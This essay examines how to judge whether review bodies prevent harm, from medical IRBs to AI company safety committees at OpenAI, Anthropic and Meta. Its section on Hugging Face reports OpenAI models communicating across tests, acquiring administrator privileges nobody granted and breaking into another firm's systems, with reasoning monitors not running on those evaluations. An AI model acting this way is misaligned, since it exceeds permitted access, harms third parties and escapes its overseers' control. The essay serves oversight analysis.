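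An AI company has the same difficulty when engineers add a safeguard because they expect reviewers to ask for it. The reviewers then find nothing wrong, so their work looks unnecessary.

### Schneider's case against ethics boards

In *The Censor's Hand*, the legal scholar Carl Schneider (2015) argues that the American system of ethics boards (IRBs) does more harm than good. He thinks the boards have little harm to prevent, because research seldom injures people badly and many of its risks are ones that patients would face in ordinary treatment. Lawsuits, employers and funders also give researchers reasons to be careful, in his view. He writes that regulators have "no direct evidence that IRBs prevented harm", a line quoted in Pacific Standard's *The Function of—and Need for—Institutional Review Boards*.

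He then turns to the drawbacks of review, which include the staff time it takes, abandoned studies and, above all, delays to useful treatments. If a treatment would save 1,000 lives a year and review delays its use by a month, about 83 people die who would have lived. A board would have to prevent a great many research injuries to make up for that. This calculation holds only if starting a study a month late means treating patients a month late, which won't always be true.

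Schneider also argues that boards make poor decisions. Different boards demand different things of the same study, so at least some of them are probably wrong. They also spend much of their effort on consent forms, which may protect hardly anyone because they have grown so long and legalistic that many participants don't read or understand them.

Schneider thinks better training or more money wouldn't solve this, because the system is badly designed. He told Inside Higher Ed that it was "virtually a model of how to regulate badly", with vague principles, few limits on what boards may do and nobody to hold them to account. He therefore wants to abolish the boards.

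In *Research Censorship on Campus*, a review of Schneider's book, Annas called the case "simultaneously over-the-top and compelling", which seems fair. Schneider has good reason to say that nobody has shown how much harm the boards prevent. But this doesn't mean they prevent none, and his conclusion requires the benefit to be small as well as unproven.

The evidence that review burdens research is also weaker than he needs. In *Burdens on Research Imposed by Institutional Review Boards*, Silberman and Kahn (2011) found convincing evidence of a burden only for studies at several sites, where each local board reviews the same plan. That is a good reason to stop duplicating reviews, which US rules have since tried to do, but it doesn't justify ending review.

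Harm may also be rare because boards prevent it. This argument is stronger for medicine than for social research, because medicine had a record of serious abuses before it had boards. But newspapers, lawsuits and doctors' own standards changed over the same decades, so we can't attribute all of the improvement to boards. The psychiatrist Robert Klitzman told IRB Advisor that there were no complete data on whether IRBs deter unethical research. He thought review had often hindered science without protecting people any better.

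### People hurt under weak review

In 2002 a 47-year-old man died in a trial of an antipsychotic drug at a Texas research centre, after 22 days of fever, severe diarrhoea, a racing heart and kidney failure. The drug's warning label listed some of these side effects, but the trial's institutional review board had not made sure that participants knew about them. The lead researcher had repeatedly handed control of the trial to a man with no US medical licence. According to *Human Subjects Research* (Kutz, 2009), the Food and Drug Administration later found that the board had repeatedly broken the rules and had not supervised the trial properly.

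Dan Markingson joined a trial of antipsychotic drugs at the University of Minnesota in 2003, while psychotic. A court had told him to follow his treatment plan or risk being committed to a hospital, so he probably could not freely refuse. The psychiatrist who treated him also ran the university's part of the trial, which the drug company AstraZeneca funded. His mother, Mary Weiss, repeatedly warned that he was getting worse and might kill himself. He stayed in the trial and killed himself in May 2004. In 2015 Minnesota's legislative auditor found serious ethical problems and conflicts of interest in the case, and the university suspended recruitment to its psychiatric drug trials.

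Defenders of review can say that a better board would have protected both men. Schneider's supporters can reply that both trials had a board and it didn't protect them. Pacific Standard notes that an IRB had reviewed, at least perfunctorily, the trial in which Markingson died.

The reply is weaker for the Texas death, because the board could have found the danger by reading the label. In Minnesota, the board could have foreseen some of the problem by asking who would judge whether a patient under a court order could consent. But Markingson got worse after the trial began, which even a perfect reading of the plan would not have revealed. Someone with the power to take him out of the trial needed to listen to his mother. A review body that approves an AI model and then stops monitoring it would miss the same kind of warning.

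We can't tell from either case how often boards succeed, because a death under weak review gets investigated, but there is nothing to investigate when good review prevents one.

### What boards do with the same study

In 2011 Lura Abbott and Christine Grady published a systematic review of 43 studies of American IRBs. The studies found large differences in how boards applied the rules, how long they took and what they decided, but contained very little about whether the boards protected anyone.

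The most revealing studies compare how different boards handle the same plan. Lee Green and colleagues (2006) did this with a study that only observed care at 43 clinics for military veterans. One site exempted it from review, ten gave it a faster review, 31 sent it to a full board and one rejected it as too risky. Twelve sites asked for changes that would have increased the risk to participants, and two insisted on them. The researchers' staff spent about 4,680 hours on the approvals.

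Other studies found similar disagreements. *Clinical Research in Vulnerable Populations* describes a genetic study of cystic fibrosis that went to 31 boards, of which 24 gave it a full review and seven gave it a faster one. It also describes two studies that went to 35 boards after the coordinating centres' own boards had approved them. The median board took 38.5 days to reach a final decision, and the slowest took 139.

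Review boards sometimes agree fairly well. *Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval* (Patel, Stevens and Puga, 2013) followed a hospital improvement study at 14 sites. Twelve boards gave it a faster review, two discussed it at a full meeting, and approval took 14 days on average. The local researchers had taken an average of 45 days to submit their applications, apparently in part because the rules were unclear.

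Boards can reasonably reach different decisions about the same study in some cases, since it may be riskier at a clinic with sicker patients. But local conditions can hardly explain why one board exempted Green's study and another rejected it. This inconsistency shows that some boards make mistakes, but not that review is useless, since most boards could still be catching real dangers.

Charles Lidz and colleagues observed 104 reviews by 20 panels at ten large medical institutions, according to *Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science*. The panels asked for changes to the consent form in 88% of the reviews, but in half of them they did not compare the study's risks with its benefits. When a study carried more than minimal risk, the panels did not address ways to reduce it in 21% of reviews. Members may have settled some of these questions before the meeting. Even so,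 the findings support Schneider's complaint about consent forms, and they show that counting requested changes reveals little about how well a board examines risk.

The wider research on ethics review has barely examined whether review prevents harm. *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research Relating to Quality and Effectiveness* (Nicholls, Hayes and colleagues, 2015) found 198 studies of ethics review from around the world. None was a controlled trial, and only seven looked at research participants. Sixteen discussed the quality or effectiveness of boards' decisions, but none of those gave a measurable definition of either term.

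Ten years later, in March 2025, *Resources to aid ethical review of clinical studies* reported that there were still no established measures of how effective ethics committees are. That October, *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research on Research Ethics Board Membership* (Tumilty, Young and colleagues, 2025) found 38 studies of boards' members and their expertise, but little evidence on what kind of membership makes a board effective. *Ethics review of multi-centre trials in India*, published in 2026, surveyed 106 researchers and 136 committee members with experience of such trials. Fewer than half considered the current process very effective, but we can't tell from their opinions whether it protected patients.

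### The fictitious medical device

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, tested three commercial IRBs in 2008 and 2009 by sending them a plan to test a fictitious medical device on people. Its investigators had invented the device, which was supposed to help women heal after surgery, along with a company whose address was a mailbox and a researcher whose medical licence was forged. The device matched several of the FDA's examples of products that pose a significant risk.

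One board called the device "probably very safe" and unanimously approved the study. Its main request was a consent form written at a fifth-grade reading level. It accepted the investigators' false claim that the FDA had cleared the device, though it could have checked the claim in a public database. The other two boards asked questions that the investigators couldn't answer. One wanted the results of the animal tests that the plan mentioned, and a member of the other called the study the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board".

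The board that approved the study was Coast IRB, in Colorado. Its chief executive told Congress that the test was illegal and harmful, and that no real client had ever defrauded the company (*Coast IRB Tells Congressional Committee Sting Operation Was Illegal and Harmful*, Applied Clinical Trials, 2009). He had a point about fraud, since reviewers can't treat every applicant as a criminal. But none of the three boards questioned the forged licence, and two rejected the plan anyway because it contained too little evidence that the device was safe, so deception alone doesn't explain Coast's approval. Coast soon received a warning letter from the FDA and decided to close (*Coast IRB to Close in Wake of GAO Investigation*, CenterWatch).

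We can't estimate from this test how many boards are this careless, because the investigators chose three boards whose initial paperwork looked light. Even if they had picked the three at random, one approval would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 91%. But the test does prove that a properly registered board with major drug companies among its clients could approve a study that two other boards considered dangerous. It also shows that an outsider can learn something about reviewers' judgement without waiting for a patient to die.

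The investigators had also registered a fake IRB with the US health department and advertised "Fast Approval!" A real company sent it a plan involving invasive surgery. The department listed the invented device company as having an approved assurance, a promise to follow the rules on human research, without checking whether the information was true. Staff at one of the boards that rejected the device said the listing had made the company seem more credible.

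### Inspections measure compliance

GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023) looked at how the government oversees the boards. The Office for Human Research Protections, the agency that had suspended research at Johns Hopkins, averaged seven inspections a year between 2010 and 2021. It oversaw boards run by more than 1,600 organisations. The FDA averaged 133 inspections a year. Its warning letters and restrictions most often concerned poor meeting minutes and missing written procedures.

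Neither agency had assessed how well the boards protected people, although official bodies had been recommending such assessments since 1998. GAO accepted that they were difficult and suggested substitutes, such as giving boards mock studies, having members of other boards audit their meetings, and asking research participants whether they felt protected.

The health department asked its advisory committee, SACHRP, for help. SACHRP (2023) recommended more inspections, training and accreditation in the short term, but admitted that these were "proxies for quality and effectiveness". A well-trained reviewer with too many studies to read may still miss a dangerous one. By December 2025, GAO had marked its recommendation on effectiveness as implemented because the agencies had consulted experts, although the department had not adopted any new measure.

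Review boards mostly publish what they can easily count. Boston University's *IRB Review Times and User Satisfaction* reports that the university finished three-quarters of its full-board reviews within 41 days in the third quarter of 2026. The university also asks researchers to rate how the board handled their studies. This information is useful, but a researcher whose dangerous study was easily approved might give the board an excellent score, so high ratings don't show that review prevents harm.

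### Thirty releases without a disaster

An AI company might prefer to judge its reviewers by results. Suppose its reviewers have approved 30 releases and none has caused serious harm. If each release independently had the same chance *p* of causing serious harm, the chance of seeing none in 30 releases would be (1 − *p*)³⁰.

| True rate of serious harm per release | Chance that 30 releases cause none |
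|---|---|
| 1% | 74% |
| 3% | 40% |
| 5% | 21% |
| 10% | 4% |

Statisticians usually set the upper limit on the rate of serious harm at the rate that would produce a clean record over 30 releases only 5% of the time. Higher rates aren't reasonably consistent with the record. Solving (1 − *p*)³⁰ = 0.05 gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/30), or about 9.5%. Dividing 3 by the number of releases gives a quick approximation of 10%. The company's record therefore can't rule out serious harm from nearly one release in ten. The true rate may be far lower, but it would take 299 releases without serious harm to bring the upper limit below 1%.

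The real uncertainty is greater because the releases aren't alike. Twenty-nine safe chatbots are weak evidence that a thirtieth model, one that can break into computer systems, is safe. Some harm may also take years to appear or never be traced to the model.

Even a very low rate of serious harm wouldn't prove that the reviewers were responsible for it. The company would need to know what would have happened without them. Suppose review halves the share of releases that cause serious harm, from 4% to 2%. A study would need more than 1,100 releases with review and as many without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. No company has that many major releases, and none should release dangerous models without review for the sake of a study.

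A trial is more realistic for minor updates that the company can withdraw within an hour. The company could randomly give half of them a short review and half a full one, then compare how many it had to withdraw from each group. If it withdrew 16 of 200 after short reviews and 8 of 200 after full ones, that would suggest full reviews catch more faults, but the difference could still be luck. The trial would provide little evidence about catastrophes, but it could show whether full reviews catch ordinary faults that short ones miss.

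### Planted cases and second opinions

For its major releases, the company has to test the reviewers' judgement more directly. One way is to plant a flaw in a submission, as GAO did, and see whether the reviewers find it. A tester might remove the longest cyberattack trials from a file, or change a result so that it contradicts the summary. Everyone at the company knows which models are real, so altering a real file is easier than inventing a model. The tester must reveal the flaw before anyone acts on the decision, and the reviewers should agree to such tests in advance.

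If reviewers find eight of ten planted flaws, their true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 45% to 97%. The test should also include some files with no planted flaw, because otherwise a board that objects to everything would get a perfect score. Friendly colleagues can warn reviewers about the test, and reviewers may learn to recognize the tester's style, so someone outside the company should design the flaws and vary them. Even then, the test covers only dangers that the tester has thought of.

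A blind second review costs less. Another panel reads the same file without knowing what the first decided, and the company investigates any disagreement, which is strong evidence that at least one panel is wrong. This would have revealed the inconsistency in how boards handled Green's study, which one board exempted and another rejected. But a manager can choose a second panel that thinks like the first, and two panels from the same company may overlook the same danger, so their agreement is only weak evidence that they are right.

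### Forecasts and near misses

Reviewers can also make predictions that somebody scores later. Before each release, they might give the probability that outside testers will get past a particular safeguard within 30 days. One way to score that forecast is the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the probability and the result, so lower is better. The result counts as 1 if the testers succeed in that time and 0 if they don't.

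Suppose testers get past the safeguard in two of ten releases. A reviewer who put the chance of failure at 20% every time has an average score of 0.16. A reviewer who put it at 80% for those two releases and 5% for the other eight scores 0.01. Both expected two failures, but only the second could tell which releases were weak, which is what the company needs from a reviewer.

Reviewers can improve their forecasting scores by choosing easy questions, so someone else should write the questions. Forecasts about blocked models are harder to score, because a model that is never released can't cause harm. Reviewers could instead predict what further tests of the blocked model will find. A reviewer who predicts common failures well may still misjudge a one-in-a-thousand catastrophe.

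Near misses are rarer but closer to the harm that review is meant to prevent. When Anthropic's monitoring found worrying behaviour in Claude Mythos Preview that a 24-hour review had missed, the company could learn about the review as well as the model. It could ask whether the reviewers had any evidence of the behaviour, and whether a longer test would have revealed it.

The number of near misses is a bad target. It may rise because models are more dangerous or because staff are reporting problems more honestly, and managers can lower it by calling incidents something else. A company should use near misses to improve its reviews and worry if its staff suddenly stop reporting any.

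### Time and the cost of delay

A company should measure how long reviews take, but it shouldn't treat speed as evidence that reviews prevent harm. Reviewers can make themselves look faster by returning a file as incomplete and restarting the clock, or by demanding so much paperwork that most of the delay comes before submission. In the hospital improvement study, measuring only the boards' 14 days would have missed the 45 days before them. The count should start when the product team first asks what it needs to submit.

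The harm from a delay depends on what would have happened without the review. If reviewers hold a model for three weeks, but the company wouldn't have had enough computers to run it during two of those weeks, the review caused only one week of delay. Product managers have a reason to leave out the other causes and exaggerate what users lost, while reviewers have a reason to do the opposite. Someone from neither team should estimate the harm and give a range.

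### What a low refusal rate means

The share of submissions that reviewers refuse or change is the easiest of these measures to misread. Suppose the review bodies at two companies each refuse one of 40 releases. At the first company, engineers talk to the reviewers months before launch, then drop three risky plans and add safeguards to twelve others. At the second, reviewers get each file the night before launch and approve all but one. The refusal rate is the same at both companies, even though the first company's reviewers may have prevented a disaster and the second's probably prevented no harm.

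Counting changes as well as refusals helps a little, but reviewers can inflate the count by correcting the wording of every safety document, much as IRBs do with consent forms. A product team can also put an obvious flaw in its plan for the reviewers to fix. The two formal delays that Kolter described show that OpenAI's safety committee sometimes acts, but not whether the delays prevented any harm.

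The company can learn more about whether review prevents harm by keeping the first version of every plan and the reviewers' dated advice. Each year an outside specialist could read a random sample of these files and judge which changes reduced a serious danger. Engineers may then start submitting reckless first drafts to make the reviewers look useful, so the specialist should also ask them privately what they would have launched without a review.

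The specialist should interpret the refusal rate together with the results from the planted cases. If reviewers rarely refuse anything and also miss most of the planted flaws, they are a rubber stamp. If they find most of the flaws and helped fix serious problems in early drafts, their low refusal rate is probably a good sign.

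## How a review body loses its effect while keeping its name

A review body that now approves almost everything may once have been good at finding flaws. A company can make it ineffective without closing it or changing its charter. Executives can act before it has decided, or deny it the staff, time and information it needs. They can split its work among several teams until nobody sees the whole risk, or weaken the rules it applies. They can also automate its decisions, or speed them up until nobody has time to think. None of this requires bad intentions, and a sensible reform can look much the same from outside.

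### Acting before the reviewers decide

Axon's ethics board influenced the company's decisions for a while. In 2019 it advised against putting face recognition on police body cameras, and the company agreed. In the spring of 2022 a majority of members voted against even a small police trial of drones carrying Tasers. Then a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Nine days later Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced that the company was developing Taser drones to stop school shootings.

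This plan was much bigger than the trial the board had rejected, and Axon had not asked the board about using the drones in schools. The nine members who resigned said they had pleaded with the company to hold back when they heard about the plan. Smith replied that he had wanted to start a public discussion, not to announce a product about to ship. He paused the project and regretted that the members had left before the company could answer their questions.

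The board was only advisory, so Axon was free to reject its advice. But rejecting advice is different from bypassing the advisers, because a company that has heard the objections may still change its plan. Smith's explanation would be more convincing if he had started the discussion with the board, which he had appointed for that purpose.

Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to review new models before release. In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the *New York Times* that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India in 2022 without the board's approval. Microsoft at first denied that the tests had used GPT-4, but after looking further it confirmed that it had run small tests that mixed Bing's results with those of an early version of the model. It said the board had not reviewed the tests beforehand but had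 approved them later.

OpenAI's directors seem to have found out about the India test by accident. According to *The Optimist* (2025), journalist Keach Hagey's biography of Sam Altman, an employee mentioned it to a director who was leaving a long board meeting at which Altman had not brought it up.

The tests were small, and the later approval suggests that they did little damage. But approval after the event is weak evidence, because refusing it would have meant accusing a company of breaking the rules. Microsoft's mistaken denial is more worrying, because it suggests that the people answering for the company couldn't easily look up which tests had used which model, let alone which had approval.

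A company can make its review body harder to bypass by requiring the reviewers' digital signature before its systems will offer a new model to any customer. Engineers could still override this in an emergency, but the override would leave a record, so nobody would have to rely on word of mouth to learn about it.

### A committee without known staff

Not For Private Gain, updated in September 2026 by Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode AI, looked for people employed to help OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company, although it had hired people to make grants and run its general operations. The nonprofit also had no chief executive. Under the agreements with the attorneys general, the company must give the nonprofit the staff and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge,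 but OpenAI has not published the contract that covers this.

OpenAI does not appear to have answered the claim directly. Its closest answer is Bret Taylor's testimony in *Musk v. Altman*. Taylor, who chairs both the company's board and the nonprofit's, was asked whether the nonprofit had staff for AI safety research. He said the company "does AI research and ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization".

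Taylor has a point about research, since a second laboratory would waste money. But the committee needs staff for the much smaller job of checking the company's analysis before the members vote on it. A few analysts who could read test logs and question engineers would be enough to start with.

Suppose five part-time members each give the committee ten hours a month, and three launches that month each come with 150 pages of evidence. At 20 pages an hour, each member would need 22.5 hours just to read everything. Two full-time analysts would add about 320 hours that month.

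Although there is no public evidence that the committee has help, it might borrow staff from the company or hire outside experts without announcing it. Borrowed staff are better than none, but they go back to their managers afterwards and may be reluctant to criticise a colleague's tests.

Christiano's appointment on September 9 seems to be the only publicly known change to the committee since then. He wrote that he was joining because he believed OpenAI could significantly reduce the risk "if OpenAI rises to the occasion". His technical knowledge will help, but adding one part-time member does not give the committee a staff. OpenAI could settle the matter by publishing the committee's budget, how many people work for it and what they can see, which is roughly what Not For Private Gain has asked for.

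### Whether OpenAI broke up its Preparedness team

The dispute over OpenAI's Preparedness team is partly about a name. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July and given its work to senior staff in existing teams, with separate people responsible for biological and cyber risks. OpenAI replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team", but the *Financial Times* has not withdrawn its report. OpenAI said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for self-improving AI, all reporting to Saachi Jain.

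Both accounts therefore describe specialists responsible for separate risks. They differ on whether these people still form a team, which matters if a danger involves more than one specialty. A model might be slightly better at biology and much better at working alone for days. The biology specialist might consider the first change too small to worry about, and the person watching for autonomy might not think about viruses. Somebody has to consider both changes together, and Jain could do it if she has the time and her specialists bring her their doubts as well as their conclusions.

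There is a good case for spreading safety specialists across engineering teams. The Next Web points out that a central team can become a place where people file warnings instead of acting on them. A specialist who sits with the engineers hears about a model's new ability weeks earlier and can suggest a fix while it is still easy to make. But that specialist may end up working for the person who wants to launch.

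OpenAI had moved in that direction a few weeks earlier. Chen (2026), in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*, reported that when Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left in July, the company put one executive in charge of both research and safety. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists three other departures that summer: the head of ethics, the former head of mission alignment and a former leader of safety teams. OpenAI had already dissolved its Superalignment team in 2024 and its Mission Alignment team in February 2026, according to Gizmodo. Any one of these changes might be sensible, but after several in under three years, staff may not know whom to warn, and outsiders can't tell who is responsible.

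In the two months after the reported break-up, OpenAI classified Astra as Critical and delayed GPT-6.1 Astra. This is evidence against the most pessimistic interpretation, because somebody could still find a danger and delay a launch. But both decisions concerned security and came soon after the Hugging Face break-in. A delay over a biological risk that nobody outside the company had heard of would be much better evidence that the new arrangement works.

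### When the rules get weaker

A company can weaken a review body by rewriting the rules it applies, even if the reviewers keep their jobs, access and meetings. Not For Private Gain accuses OpenAI of doing this with its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it calls a "watered-down version" of the *Preparedness Framework*. The newer framework omits the older one's commitment to halt development at the Critical level. The older one also commits OpenAI to working with outsiders on tests, while under the newer one OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" from them. The newer framework applies largely to models released to the public, whereas the older one also covers some internal use.

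OpenAI answered that the two frameworks complement each other. Its decision to slow its work in August, after the early evidence on Astra, fits that answer. Fortune (2026) described this as the first time OpenAI had paused parts of AI development over safety concerns. The company was following the older framework, though no law required it to.

By September 2026, OpenAI had not updated its *Preparedness Framework* for 17 months, although the company had promised to review it at least once a year. The framework still described OpenAI as it was before the 2025 reorganisation and did not mention the committee's power to halt a release.

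The law may have encouraged this arrangement. If a state can fine a company for breaking its own published rules, the company has a reason to put modest promises in the document the state enforces and ambitious ones somewhere else. That is better than having no ambitious promises, but it means OpenAI would face the smallest legal penalty for breaking its most ambitious ones.

Anthropic changed its main policy openly in February 2026. It dropped its commitment to pause and divided its safeguards into those it would adopt whatever its competitors did and those it recommended for the whole industry. It also began publishing a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals on which it grades its own progress. Anthropic describes these as public goals rather than "hard commitments".

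Anthropic gave three reasons. First, its tests were more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high. A laboratory trial might have helped, but by the time one finished, more powerful models were available. Second, governments had acted more slowly than the company had hoped. Third, no single company could put in place some of the safeguards it might need later, and Anthropic cited a RAND report that found the highest level of security against theft "currently not possible".

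These are serious reasons, and the third is hard to answer because a reviewer can't enforce a requirement that nobody knows how to meet. Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the change but became more positive as they studied it. They argue that if Anthropic had kept the pause commitment, it would either have fallen behind by obeying it or used the exception for reckless competitors. Using the exception would have given it a reason to understate how much danger its own models added. They prefer an honest change to a promise the company wouldn't keep. Anthropic also kept its existing safeguards and promised to try to match any competitor's better ones if the cost was similar.

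Still, the new policy requires less of the company in some places where the old requirements were about to apply. Under the old version, Anthropic would have had to make a positive case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level once a model could do all the work of a junior remote researcher. Version 3.0 removed that threshold and kept only a higher one, for a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. It also moved protection against theft by a hostile state to the list of recommendations for the industry.

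When a requirement becomes a goal, reviewers can no longer object that the policy forbids a launch and instead have to persuade executives that the launch is unwise. Williams and Freund also worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the new reports. They suggest that Anthropic could promise a minimum number of staff or amount of money for the goals in its roadmap. A small promise of that kind would be easy to check, and Anthropic could keep it whatever its competitors did.

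### Meta's automated risk reviews

For years, Meta's product teams needed approval from human reviewers before launching a new feature on Facebook or Instagram. In May 2025 the US broadcaster NPR reported, citing internal documents, that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of these risk assessments. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an instant decision, with a list of requirements to meet before launch. The team itself would then confirm that it had met the requirements.

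Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still handle new and complicated ones. The documents showed that it was also considering automation for sensitive subjects, including AI safety and risks to young people. Former employees told NPR that product managers were not privacy experts and that their bosses judged them mainly on how fast they launched products.

In October 2025 Meta laid off staff in its risk organisation, more than 100 of them, according to the *New York Times*. The executive in charge told employees that the company had moved from reviews tailored to each product to a more consistent and automated process. Meta said the cuts reflected how mature its review programme had become.

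This could be legitimate streamlining. Most changes to a social network are harmless, and having a person approve every new button colour protects nobody. Software also applies its rules consistently, unlike the ethics boards that disagreed about the same clinic study. The danger is that the product team answers the questionnaire, and the software can't detect when the team has failed to mention that a teenager will use the feature.

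Meta could test its automated approvals by having people review a random sample from scratch. If they checked 300 and found no serious mistakes, the true rate of serious mistakes would probably be below 1%. But if the software approved 20,000 changes a year, a 1% rate would still mean 200 serious mistakes. Meta does not appear to have published any such figure. Layoffs also make the automation hard to reverse, because the experts who could spot the software's mistakes have left.

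### What OpenAI knew before the attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI staff saw several warnings in the months before the company's models broke into Hugging Face, so that period is a good test of OpenAI's oversight. The table draws on accounts by Not For Private Gain and the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit. These accounts rely largely on what OpenAI later disclosed.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff knew or did |
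|---|---|
| May | A team noticed AI agents from separate tests communicating with each other, but did not understand what this meant |
| June 27 | Staff linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity evaluation and advised that stopping it "was not required" |
| July 4 | An outage revealed that agents had gained administrator privileges; staff revoked these, patched the system and carried on training |
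| July 7 | Staff resumed the cybersecurity evaluations |
| July 16 | Hugging Face disclosed an attack on its systems, which OpenAI then traced to its own models |
| July 21 | OpenAI disclosed its models' role |

This was less simple than it looks in hindsight. Engineers at a large company see crashes and strange log entries every day, and in May nobody had a reason to expect an attack on another firm. But by July 4 staff knew that models had acquired privileges nobody had given them. That should have been enough reason to have someone outside the testing team decide whether to resume, and three days was enough time to ask for that decision.

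It isn't known whether anyone told the Safety and Security Committee about the warnings. Almost all the public knows about its role is that OpenAI said it would oversee the investigation into the attack. The committee's chair, Kolter, had not commented publicly on the recent incidents by mid-September, according to *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian report based on TechCrunch's coverage.

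If staff told the committee nothing, they may not have broken any rule, because the committee's power to halt a release covers launches, and the models were being tested, not launched. A committee can therefore keep all its powers over releases while the danger moves to an earlier stage, when nobody has to consult it.

The automatic monitoring had a similar gap. The software that reads models' reasoning for signs of trouble did not run on these evaluations. OpenAI explained that it had concentrated its monitoring on internal use and its largest training runs, which it reasonably but mistakenly considered the riskiest.

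Since then, OpenAI has required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools, and for all of Astra's work with tools. It estimated that this monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored, a substantial amount that suggests the company took the problem seriously. It kept many of Astra's workloads paused until they met stricter security rules. It also invited METR to investigate and published its own technical report. According to Fortune, OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but that the incident had made them more urgent.

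These changes mostly concern software and on-call engineers. OpenAI does not seem to have published a rule about which incidents staff must report to the committee, or how quickly. A rule requiring staff to report within 24 hours any model that gains access nobody gave it would have brought the July 4 outage to the committee before the evaluations resumed.

### Three dismissals and a resignation

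At the start of October, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak was METR's technical contact for it. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information and broken its trust (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

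Korbak, Wang and Balesni answered on October 8 with a letter to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they deny leaking a story about how hard Astra was to monitor or dealing with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. They describe the investigation as unprecedented, with internal policies "being developed in real time". In the letter, they ask OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside auditors work inside the company, to avoid models whose reasoning nobody can monitor, and to write down how staff may work with outside safety groups.

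Their accounts differ. Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally that it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR. Wang said she was told it was for looking at an executive's email. According to the letter, she had been given that access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it, but it didn't. She then opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes. Balesni believes the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

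OpenAI replied the next day that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, including several clear violations of its information-handling policies, but gave no details.

Outsiders can't tell which account is right. Employers often have legal reasons not to discuss why they dismissed someone, so OpenAI's silence isn't evidence of guilt. The researchers, understandably, put their conduct in the best light. But the dismissals can do harm even if OpenAI is right about the facts. Colleagues who don't know what the three did wrong can't be sure how to avoid it, so their safest choice is to talk less to outside investigators.

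The committee that received the letter could help by reading the personnel files in private and then stating publicly whether the policies existed in writing when the three acted, and whether their safety work played any part in the decision. The public reply to the letter came from the company. The committee may also have replied privately.

David Robinson resigned at about the same time. He had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay in *The Atlantic* on October 3, he wrote that the company's culture was broken and that hurrying from one launch to the next left too little room for care. OpenAI said it was continuing to strengthen its safety and security practices. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026)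 notes that TechCrunch reported no connection between his departure and the dismissals.

Robinson mainly criticises OpenAI for learning by trial and error. It releases a model, looks for problems and improves the protections, which he argues "guarantees periodic failures" that grow as the models do. He wants AI laboratories to be run like nuclear plants, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*. The comparison is imperfect, because a nuclear plant hardly changes for decades, and careful early use of AI models has revealed behaviour that tests missed. But trial and error is a good method only if the company and everyone else can survive and repair the errors. Robinson also saw the reviews of 12 launches up close, which makes his complaint about haste more credible than an outsider's.

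### Signs an outsider can check

A reform that removes waste should still leave someone with the authority to stop a launch before it happens and the evidence to justify doing so. Outsiders can look for some of the consequences, even though they can't watch the meetings.

| What the company changes | It is probably streamlining if | It may be hollowing out if |
|---|---|---|
| It launches before review is complete | It had a written rule for emergencies and reports each use | Outsiders learn of it from a former employee |
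| It cuts the reviewers' budget or staff | Their workload falls too, and they say they can cope | The number of launches rises and the reviewers' staffing is secret |
| It spreads a team's work around | It names one person who combines the risks and can delay a launch | Nobody outside can find out who made the last decision |
| It rewrites a rule | It publishes both versions, and the new rule still forbids something | It drops the rule shortly before a model would have broken it |
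| It automates reviews | People recheck a random sample and publish the error rate | The product team answers the questions and nobody checks the answers |

None of these signs is conclusive. A company might keep its reviewers' staffing secret out of habit, and a company that wanted to look strict could delay an unimportant model and publicize the delay. Several signs pointing the same way are much stronger evidence than any one of them.

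The easiest sign to check is the timing of a rule change, because this takes only two dated documents. Anthropic weakened its rules before its models reached the highest levels and explained why, so people could at least argue about the decision in advance. OpenAI still had no written standard for Critical models when Astra reached that level.

### Whether reviewers should resign

Resignations have revealed information that nothing else did. The public learned about the India test from a researcher who had left. In May 2024 Kokotajlo's refusal to sign an exit agreement also helped expose OpenAI's practice of threatening to take away departing employees' shares if they criticised the company. OpenAI then abandoned the practice. That month Jan Leike, who had led the Superalignment team, resigned and wrote that safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products". OpenAI announced its Safety and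 Security Committee less than two weeks later. The company may have been planning the committee anyway, but the timing suggests that the criticism at least sped it up.

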